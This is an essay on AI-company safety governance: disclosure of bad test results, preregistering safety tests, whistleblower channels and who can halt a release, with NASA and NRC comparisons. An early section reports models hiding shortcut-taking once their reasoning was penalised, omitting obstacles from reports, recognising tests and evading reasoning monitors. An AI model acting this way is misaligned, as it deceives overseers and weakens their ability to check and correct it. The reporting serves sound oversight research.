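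Other companies may conclude from the verdicts against Meta that they should do less research into the effects of their products. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) describes how Meta hired social scientists partly to show that it took these effects seriously, and how their work then became evidence against it. The juries punished Meta for concealing dangers and failing to warn people, not for doing research, but a company that had never studied its users would have had fewer damaging documents to hand over. Platformer reports that Meta had already cut internal research sharply after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked its studies in 2021.

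### Adverse results that developers published themselves

AI developers also publish findings that reflect badly on their own models. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that during training it had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts (ways of appearing to complete a task without doing it properly), but had accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, so anyone checking only its reasoning would have thought it had improved. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

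OpenAI published several faults with its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the previous model did. The system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, also reports that Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. These findings are awkward for OpenAI because they give readers a reason to trust its other test results less.

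Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it gives its arguments about how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. The safety framework it adopted in February 2026 calls for a report every three to six months. In a pilot report from October 2025, Anthropic examined whether its models might secretly work against the people using them, and judged the risk of a resulting catastrophe to be very low but not negligible.

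These disclosures are evidence against the idea that AI companies bury everything unwelcome, but they did the companies fairly little harm. Google used its mistake to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning, OpenAI could report that added instructions in its coding tool substantially reduced the omissions, and Anthropic's conclusion was reassuring. None of the findings kept a product off the market. A finding that would stop a launch or lose a company a large customer is a harder test of its openness, and outsiders are least able to observe how companies handle such findings.

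A more basic limit of voluntary disclosure is that readers can't see how many results a company withheld. Suppose one company runs 40 safety tests, gets 4 bad results and publishes everything. Another runs 50 tests, gets 14 bad results, and publishes the 36 good ones and 4 of the bad ones. Both companies have published 40 results, 4 of them bad, and readers cannot tell which company withheld the other 10. Publishing more wouldn't help unless readers also knew how many tests each company had run.

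In defence of Meta's virtual-reality research, Stone said the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being since 2022. That count does not show which questions the lawyers refused, and Savage replied that approval did not mean a study took place. Meta approved her proposal for research on how to establish users' ages, then dropped it. Meta says it was already developing other measures, while Savage says the parental controls it mentioned were available before the approval.

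### Registering tests in advance

Turner could measure the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA held a list of them. Trial registration later made such a list public, and AI developers could in principle register their safety tests publicly too. Before testing a model, the developer would enter the name and version of the test, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the pass mark, and a date for reporting the result. The entry could also state what the company will do if the model fails.

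Fixing the pass mark and the number of attempts matters because chance strongly affects the result when a model's true success rate is close to the pass mark. Suppose a model fails a test if it completes 10 or more of 50 dangerous tasks, and its true success rate is 22%. It should fail, but it will pass by luck about 31% of the time. If the developer can run three equally demanding versions and report only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.69³, or about 67%. The increase would be smaller if the versions shared tasks. A developer could also get a pass by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities, so the entry would have to specify that effort too.

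A register would also help with disputes like the one over Project Mercury. If Meta had recorded in advance what the pilot had to achieve for the study to continue, anyone could check whether the study stopped because the pilot fell short.

The company being tested can't hold the register, because it could remove entries. A government body that already tests unreleased models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, has the expertise and can keep secrets, but a government that wants its own AI industry to succeed isn't neutral. A nonprofit would have less of a conflict of interest but no power to compel anyone.

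Developers have to keep some details of safety tests secret. If test questions became public, they could end up in a model's training data, and the model would then pass from memory. Tests for help with biological weapons can themselves contain dangerous information. A published test plan might also tell competitors about an unreleased model. A developer could avoid much of this by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the plan before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. The developer could later show the full plan to the public or an inspector, who could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. The hash would prove that this plan existed before the test, but not that the developer ran no other tests.

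That gap is much harder to close for AI than for medicine. A drug trial needs patients, hospitals and ethics committees, so many outsiders know about it. An AI developer can run a test on its own computers in an afternoon, see the result, and register the test the next morning as if it had not yet been run. To prevent this, someone independent would have to compare the register with the company's computer logs, or run the test with questions the developer had never seen. Registration would also miss dangers that nobody was looking for, such as the one created by Google's training mistake.

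Computer scientists have tried registration on a small scale. At a 2020 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewers judged proposals before the researchers had run their experiments. The following year, in *Preregistering NLP research*, Emiel van Miltenburg and colleagues recommended the practice for research on language technology. Both efforts addressed ordinary research, where the main worry is that researchers adjust a hypothesis to fit their data. Frontier developers' safety frameworks set some danger thresholds in advance, but the companies write and revise these themselves, and the thresholds don't amount to a full list of tests. No frontier developer seems to have put its release tests in an outside register.

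Medical journals got drug companies to register trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. AI developers don't need a journal to release a model or its system card, so the pressure would have to come from elsewhere, such as large customers refusing to rely on unregistered tests or a regulator requiring registration. Neither would achieve much without penalties for missing results, and such penalties are still the weakest part of the drug registers.

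## Why employees stay silent, and what reporting channels change

A public register of safety tests would reveal a missing result only if the company had entered the test. Otherwise, the public would probably learn of the test only from an employee. But an employee who reports a problem risks their career, while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

### The employee's choice

Let h be the chance that a report is heard, meaning that it gets the problem fixed, and B the value the employee places on having it fixed. Let r be the chance of retaliation, and R what retaliation would cost the employee. An employee who weighs only these will report if

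h × B > r × R.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that her colleagues botched a test for dangerous behaviour. She would give up $200,000 to have it fixed, and losing her job would cost her $600,000 in pay and shares. If she tells her manager, she thinks she has a 20% chance of being heard and a 10% chance of being fired in retaliation. The expected good is 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000 and the expected cost is 0.1 × $600,000 = $60,000, so she keeps quiet. She would report only if she thought being heard was more than three times as likely as retaliation, and she thinks it is only twice as likely.

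If the fault could do $100 million of damage, a 20% chance of preventing it is worth $20 million to the public. The engineer is in the same position as the company that pays for a delay but not for most of the damage from an accident, so staying silent makes sense for her even though it is very bad for everyone else.

A reporting channel can change h or r. The figures below are illustrative.

| Route | Chance of being heard | Chance of retaliation | Expected good | Expected cost |
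|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own manager | 20% | 10% | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Anonymous note | 12% | 4% | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Anonymous line with two-way messages | 18% | 4% | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| A recipient outside her management line | 35% | 12% | $70,000 | $72,000 |
| Her own manager, with a reply due in 30 days | 32% | 10% | $64,000 | $60,000 |

Anonymity lowers the risk of retaliation but doesn't remove it, because only a few people may know about the test. It also makes the report easier to dismiss, since nobody can question the sender. In this example the two effects cancel out. Letting an investigator and the anonymous sender exchange messages restores most of the lost credibility, and the engineer then reports.

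A recipient with no stake in the release date is more likely to act on an employee's report. But her manager may resent her for bypassing him, and in the table that small extra risk is enough to keep her quiet.

A promised reply helps mainly because she learns when the report has failed. If she has heard nothing useful after 30 days, she can go to a regulator. If that would fix the problem 15% of the time, her overall chance of success rises from 20% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 32%, which is just enough, provided that going outside adds no further risk.

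An employee has less reason to report a fault if her colleagues also know about it. If she sees an even chance that one of them will report it anyway, she can expect her own report to achieve only half as much. Five people who know about the same fault can all stay silent for this reason.

### Research on silence

The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that silence often comes from the organization rather than from a few timid people. In their theory, managers fear criticism, assume that staff are self-interested and that management knows best, and see agreement as a sign of health. They therefore keep decisions at the top and react badly to objections. Employees compare experiences and come to believe that speaking up is dangerous (a high r) and changes nothing (a low h). The paper presented no new data to test the theory.

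Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin then interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. About a quarter thought speaking up would achieve nothing, and slightly fewer feared punishment. Most said colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it.

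Forty interviews can't establish how common silence is, and many of the concerns were about things like a colleague's competence rather than a hazard. But the reasons people gave suggest that policy has limits, since a company that forbids managers to dismiss someone for reporting a problem still can't stop colleagues from thinking less of that person.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked for the unspoken rules behind such decisions in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), beginning with interviews at a large technology company. They identified five beliefs:

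- The boss will take criticism of a project personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over the boss's head.
- You should not embarrass the boss in public.
- Speaking up harms your career.

Two of these beliefs played a part in the shuttle accidents. Managers wanted numbers that Boisjoly did not have before the Challenger launch, and on Columbia Rodney Rocha would not go over his superiors' heads.

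In Detert and Edmondson's later surveys, people who held these beliefs more strongly reported more silence, even after the researchers controlled for other differences between people and workplaces. The same people reported both their beliefs and their silence, so some may have adopted a belief afterwards to justify having kept quiet. If the beliefs do cause silence, a new reporting channel will work slowly at first, because employees bring the beliefs from earlier jobs.

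### Internal reports and later lawsuits

The best-known evidence that reporting channels help companies comes from the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. Their paper, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), analyzes nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, obtained from NAVEX, a firm that runs reporting lines for other companies. Companies whose employees used the system more later faced fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and paid less. In an early version of the study, one standard deviation more reports (roughly the typical difference between companies) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

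This correlation doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because good management could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Suppose well-run companies receive 40 reports a year and face one lawsuit, while badly run ones receive 20 reports and face two. Companies with more reports would then face fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. Stubben and Welch adjusted for differences such as company size, but trust between staff and managers is much harder to measure. Every company in the data had also chosen to buy a reporting system.

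A company could get better evidence by opening a new channel in randomly chosen divisions first and comparing them with the rest. The comparison might still provide little evidence about rare disasters, since most reports to these channels concern everyday matters such as harassment or theft.

On its *AI Companies* page, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, uses the study to argue that better reporting policies benefit companies. But Stubben and Welch counted reports and did not rate policies. The page also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells reporting systems. Of the companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said they had uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their reporting channels. That is encouraging for detecting fraud, where the loss shows up in the accounts, but a dangerous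 model may cause no loss until after its release.

### OpenAI's policy of January 2026

OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). At the time, the company was still asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. That October it published a three-page policy on raising concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is a 13-page revision that covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently.

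Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two working days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case, and an investigator then gathers documents and interviews those involved. Barring unusual circumstances, the person who made the report gets an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation or harassment, the company may also contact them 30 to 45 days after the case closes to ask whether they have suffered for reporting.

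OpenAI's policy defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, including worries about weak safeguards or gaps in the launch process. OpenAI prefers staff to raise such concerns in ordinary discussion, but staff can also take them to the Compliance team. That team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI describes this review as "not considered a formal investigation in nature". The employee is told when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for it.

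There is a reasonable case for handling safety concerns this way, because many are honest disagreements and an investigation designed to find wrongdoing would suit them badly. The review also usefully checks whether a warning reached the right people. On the night before Challenger's launch, it would have revealed that the shuttle programme's manager had not heard Thiokol's objection, but the answer would have been needed within hours. If the right people heard a warning and rejected it for a poor reason, the review would not find that failure, and the concern may go no further.

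The boundary between misconduct and safety concerns creates another difficulty. An intentional breach of safety policy counts as misconduct, while failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety framework, is listed as a safety concern. An employee who discovers that a required test was never run will seldom know whether someone skipped it on purpose. Whether the report gets an investigator and a deadline may therefore depend on intent, which only an investigation could establish.

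OpenAI staff can file reports and exchange messages with the company anonymously. The company states that it cannot use the system's metadata to identify them. They may also go to Congress, or to any government body with authority to receive the report, without telling OpenAI first. Contact with anyone else is riskier, because the policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. The October 2026 dismissals involved contacts with METR and Redwood. Because both are nonprofits rather than public authorities, the protection for outside reports would not clearly have covered those contacts.

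The policy's definition of retaliation includes subtle treatment, such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employer that wanted to punish a critic would probably call the punishment feedback or performance management. The policy has no appeal procedure and no commitment to publish figures on its use.

### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, revised in February 2026, that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling catastrophic risks from its models. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates AI companies twice a year, Anthropic wrote that a separate internal policy covers violations of law and of other company rules, but it has not published that policy.

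Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework, and the board receives an update every quarter. An officer with technical knowledge and authority is more likely to understand a report and act on it, which raises h. But the officer is also responsible for carrying out the framework, so a report that the company has broken it may be a complaint about the officer's own work. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) names the officer at the time as Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Under the version AIWI read, reports about the officer went to the company's president, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but keeps those reports among senior executives.

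The narrow scope matters most when the framework itself is the problem. An employee who thinks its thresholds are too lax has no breach to report, and neither does one who finds that a product distresses teenagers, unless the framework addresses that harm. Anthropic also gives staff a general forum for safety suggestions and an emergency system for possible harmful use of its services, but its public description mentions anonymity only for the channel for reporting breaches of the framework. The February revision added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help employees who are unsure.

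The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for two-way anonymous reporting and for protecting staff who take concerns to outside AI safety bodies. Anthropic also got full marks for protecting staff who report that a company has deceived outside evaluators or blocked the publication of safety results, which is central to preventing suppression. OpenAI scored 2 out of 10 on that item. Anthropic scored zero on acknowledging reports within seven days, giving feedback within three months and allowing an appeal.

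| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern about harm from its AI | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Usual recipient | Compliance team for safety concerns; several options for misconduct | Responsible Scaling Officer, with quarterly updates to the board |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages |
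| Reply | Deadlines for misconduct but not for safety concerns | No credit for deadlines from the Future of Life Institute |
| Appeal | None | None credited |
| Outside reporting | Government bodies and Congress | Government bodies and, on the Institute's reading, outside AI safety bodies |
| Published outcomes | None promised | Some figures shared informally in the past |

OpenAI's policy is better for an employee worried about a harm that no rule covers, because it at least gives them a defined way to raise the concern. Anthropic's is probably better for reporting a clear breach of the company's safety framework, because the report goes to someone with the authority to act. Neither policy gives the employee a way to challenge the company's response internally.

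### Outside ratings

AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its 2024 policy. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that the revision at least partly met eight of them. AIWI welcomed the deadlines and the separate category for AI safety, and called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI developer had published. It also found no mention of appeals, little evidence that the Compliance team is independent of executives, and no plan to monitor how well the system works. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so AIWI's campaign may have influenced the changes less than the count suggests.

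AIWI also warns that employees usually cannot go to court to enforce a company's promise not to retaliate. Although the group campaigns for better internal channels, it advises people with serious concerns to consult an independent lawyer before using one.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scores reporting policies on 29 points drawn mainly from international standards. In July 2026 it gave these averages out of 10:

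| Company | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google | 5.6 | Company's survey answers |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 4.7 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | Survey answers from 2025 |

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The Institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous reporting, although the policy provides for it. Full marks on that criterion would have raised OpenAI's average to 5.6. But OpenAI also received full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, and AIWI found no such process in the policy. Correcting both scores would leave the average unchanged.

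Google's score is harder to trust because outsiders can't read the policy behind it. Google DeepMind has published no reporting policy of its own. Google's code of conduct describes ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, and the company supplied further details in its survey answers. AIWI cites a separate comparison of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google's system among the bottom three. The two studies used different standards and compared Google with different companies, but the gap between their results is a good reason not to rely on a company's description of itself.

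Meta publishes only a summary of its whistleblower policy. It told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a confidential channel, with the option of anonymity, for employees to report breaches of its AI safety framework or catastrophic dangers. Reports would go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The Institute's reviewers considered Meta's written policy reasonable but marked the company down for this record.

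xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no public policy either. It has stated that employees may raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies, which gives them little idea of what would happen if they reported a less immediate danger internally.

Some companies have resisted even the request to publish. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

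The ratings assess companies' written policies. The Future of Life Institute found that the treatment of people who spoke up at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match those policies. It collected its evidence before the October dismissals, which *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats as a warning against letting AI companies regulate themselves.

### Whether AI staff trust the channels

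No company seems to have published a survey of whether its staff trust its reporting channels. The Future of Life Institute suggests a benchmark of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It rated nine companies and gave each a zero for measuring how well its reporting system works. Companies elsewhere publish more. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which released statistics on whistleblowing cases.

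AIWI, which has interviewed and surveyed people inside AI companies, reports that many don't know about their company's reporting system or don't understand it, and that some suspect a report would be useless or even a trap. One person expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former employee said that managers automatically learned when someone took the training on reporting. If so, even finding out how to report could mark an employee as a possible critic. AIWI gives no sample size or percentages, and people who answer a whistleblowing group's questions are probably more worried than their colleagues, so these accounts show that some employees distrust the system but not how many.

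In a Movchan Agency survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). When asked why, 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them and 40% said they feared losing equity. The question is very broad, since keeping quiet once about an exaggerated accuracy figure would count. The 82% is also close to the 85% in the 2003 interviews, so it gives no reason to think AI workers are unusually silent. The fear of losing equity is more distinctive. It increases R in the inequality, and a reporting channel doesn't reduce that fear unless the company also protects the equity of people who report.

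Employees' fear of reporting internally has some basis. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays rewards for tips about financial wrongdoing. About 75% of successful whistleblowers had first raised the matter inside their company, but people who did so made up 95% of the retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups, so they give no reliable ratio. If the groups were the same, internal reporters would suffer retaliation about six times as often as people who went straight to the regulator, but the true ratio could be quite different. Part of the gap must also exist because an employer can't punish someone for a confidential report it doesn't know about, which supports anonymous reporting as much as going outside the company.

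Employees also judge the risk of retaliation by what happens to their coworkers. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the employees who remain take a dismissal as a warning even when nobody can prove it was retaliation. In the worked example, the engineer would use an anonymous line with two-way messages when she put the chance of retaliation at 4%. If a coworker's dismissal leads her to double that estimate, her expected cost rises to $48,000 against an expected good of $36,000, and she stays silent although the channel has not changed. This happens even if the company had a sound reason for the dismissal that it could not disclose. A company could give her better evidence by publishing how many people had used the channel, how many of them still worked there a year later, and how many of their reports led to a change.

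## Who inside an AI company can stop a release

What happens after someone reports a warning depends on the authority of the person who receives it. If that person has only a right to be heard, the decision-maker must consider their objection, and sometimes answer it, but can still go ahead with the release. A power to stop is stronger because the release cannot go ahead until whoever holds that power agrees.

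Suppose a safety team at the company in the earlier example persuades every manager that the chance of a fault is 2%. The company still releases the product, because it would still pay for only a tenth of the damage. A veto would change the outcome if its holder had nothing to gain from the release. However, that person may also block too many releases, since they lose little by stopping a safe product.

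Executives can weaken a safety team's veto without overruling it. An executive who sets the team's budget can leave it with too few people to test anything, and one who appoints its members can replace them after an unwelcome decision. The reporting line determines whom the team has to worry about displeasing and whether anyone more senior hears about a disagreement.

### NASA's two chains of command

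After Columbia, CAIB recommended that NASA give control of technical requirements, and of every waiver, to an engineering authority funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA eventually settled on two chains of command. In one, programme managers run each project and answer for its cost and schedule. The other, called the technical authority, consists of engineers, safety specialists and doctors who work alongside the programme managers but are appointed and funded from outside the programme. When a risk threatens human life, the technical authority must agree that it is acceptable, the crew must consent to it, and the programme manager must formally accept it. Under these rules, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint on his own boosters without agreement from outside his programme.

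In 2003 the agency also opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, again with money from headquarters. The center runs its own tests, and any employee can ask it to examine a problem. This helps engineers who have a concern but no data, like the Columbia analysts who could not get pictures of the wing.

NASA has a formal dissent procedure for disagreements that remain. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and the points where they differ, then present them jointly to the next level of both chains. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal as far as the head of NASA. Under a formal dissent, Reinartz could not have decided by himself, as he did on the night before Challenger's launch, that Aldrich did not need to know about Thiokol's objection.

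### The nuclear regulator's dissent process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, gives its staff a strong right to be heard but no power to stop anything. An employee with a "differing professional opinion" first discusses it informally, then files a written objection. A small panel of colleagues examines it, and the employee can propose candidates for one seat. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and gives written reasons. The employee can appeal to the agency's top manager and can ask the NRC to publish the file. A separate procedure lets employees refuse to endorse a document and attach their objection, so that the official who signs the document sees both.

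In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that key equipment could survive an earthquake on nearby faults. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September, and the plant kept its licence throughout. This was overruling rather than suppression, whether or not Peck was right, because people who had examined his evidence answered him in writing and the public eventually got the file.

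Peck's case took about fourteen months, while AI developers now release new models within weeks of each other. A company could still copy most of the process on a shorter timetable. The appeal would be the most useful part to add, since neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published reporting policy seems to include one.

### Starliner returns without its crew

NASA's reforms faced a hard test in 2024. That June, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on a test flight planned to last about eight days. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters failed as it approached the station, though four recovered. Engineers then fired a similar thruster on the ground and found that heat had made a seal swell, which restricted the flow of propellant. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the crew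 home safely. On 24 August NASA decided to return the capsule without them, and the astronauts came home the following March in a SpaceX capsule.

Steve Stich, who managed the programme for NASA, explained that nobody could predict well enough how the thrusters would behave. Unlike before Challenger's launch, missing data counted against the people who wanted to go ahead. But NASA had weeks to decide and another company's capsule to use, so the case doesn't show how well its procedures would work with only a few hours to decide.

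Starliner landed safely that September, but one safe landing is weak evidence that NASA was too cautious, because even a capsule with a 1 in 20 risk of killing its crew would usually land safely.

The later inquiry was much more critical of NASA. Its 311-page report came out in February 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The report found that "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns", together with faulty hardware and gaps in testing, had put the crew at unacceptable risk, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*. Jared Isaacman, by then the head of NASA, called decision-making and leadership a more troubling failure than the hardware, Scientific American reports. NASA had still not found the root cause of the thruster failures.

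Isaacman also reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, the category that includes Challenger and Columbia. He said NASA should have done this at the start, and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule (ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner’s botched astronaut flight* (2026)). According to ArcaMax, a Type A classification would have triggered an independent review straight away, so NASA's choice of a milder one delayed an outside examination of its own decisions.

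The report did credit the mission with "preserving crew safety", according to Michigan Public (2026), so NASA's checks seem to have worked better for the return than for the launch. Thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed Starliner flight in 2022, and NASA sent up a crew without fully explaining those failures. The technical authority could have withheld its agreement to the crewed launch but did not.

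### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets up a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders who review test results and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. Leaders may also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", so its right to be heard is fairly weak. However, OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, so they may find out when leaders go against its advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, still refers readers to these rules.

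The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, has more power. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that it could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever done so. The committee relies largely on the company to tell it when something is wrong.

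Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. This gave the Officer something close to a veto, but Jared Kaplan, who held the post, is a founder with a large stake in the company's success.

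The Trust is a small group of people with no shares in Anthropic. They choose their own successors and have the right to elect a majority of the company's directors. They cannot block a model's release themselves, but the directors they elect could replace a chief executive who insisted on it. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

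At Google DeepMind, executives lead the councils that review safety. Under the February 2025 version of its safety framework, the company draws up a response plan when tests suggest that a model is nearing a dangerous capability, and a body such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council must approve the plan. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, after years of talks, Google had rejected DeepMind's request for a legal structure that would have given the parent company less control over DeepMind's most powerful AI.

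| Body | Who chooses its members | What it may see | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Test results and safeguard reports | Recommends |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Any report it requires | Can halt it |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Test results and safeguard reports | Approved it jointly with the chief executive (2025 rules) |
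| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its trustees | Notice of release decisions and some other major actions | Indirect, through the directors it elects |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Google and DeepMind | Response plans | Approve the plan |

### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal authority to do so but gave no details. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

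It is unclear whether the directors who dismissed Sam Altman from OpenAI were acting on a safety finding. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, blamed a breakdown in trust and concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the board did not know about that release in time to stop it.

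A committee that tried to block a model today might face similar pressure from staff and investors. But delaying one product threatens a company much less than removing its chief executive would, and the committee could improve its chances by explaining its reasons.

### Budgets and reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI's Superalignment team did not control the computing power it was promised. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024, *Fortune* reported, citing half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to this and managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's computing power grew. Spread evenly, the pledge came to 5% of the 2023 amount per year. That would be less than 2% of the total in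 a year when the company used three times the 2023 amount.

Early in 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams. The Next Web calls the team the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's mission. The team had no known say over releases, so closing it probably did little to weaken anyone's power to stop a release.

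That July, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the same month. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the company had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks.

OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its story to say the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report, and that both sides agree that separate leaders now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The dispute may therefore be partly about whether these specialists still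 count as a team.

Scandinaro was OpenAI's head of Preparedness. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that the advertisement for the job put its holder in charge of carrying out the Preparedness Framework. If nobody has replaced him, it is unclear who now does that.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI showed in 2026 that it was willing to hold back a valuable model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it had also suspended some training for two weeks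 after the Hugging Face attack and did not restart a large training run until 28 August.

These precautions were expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI also risked losing ground to Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that it did not need to slow down (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Axios, 2026).

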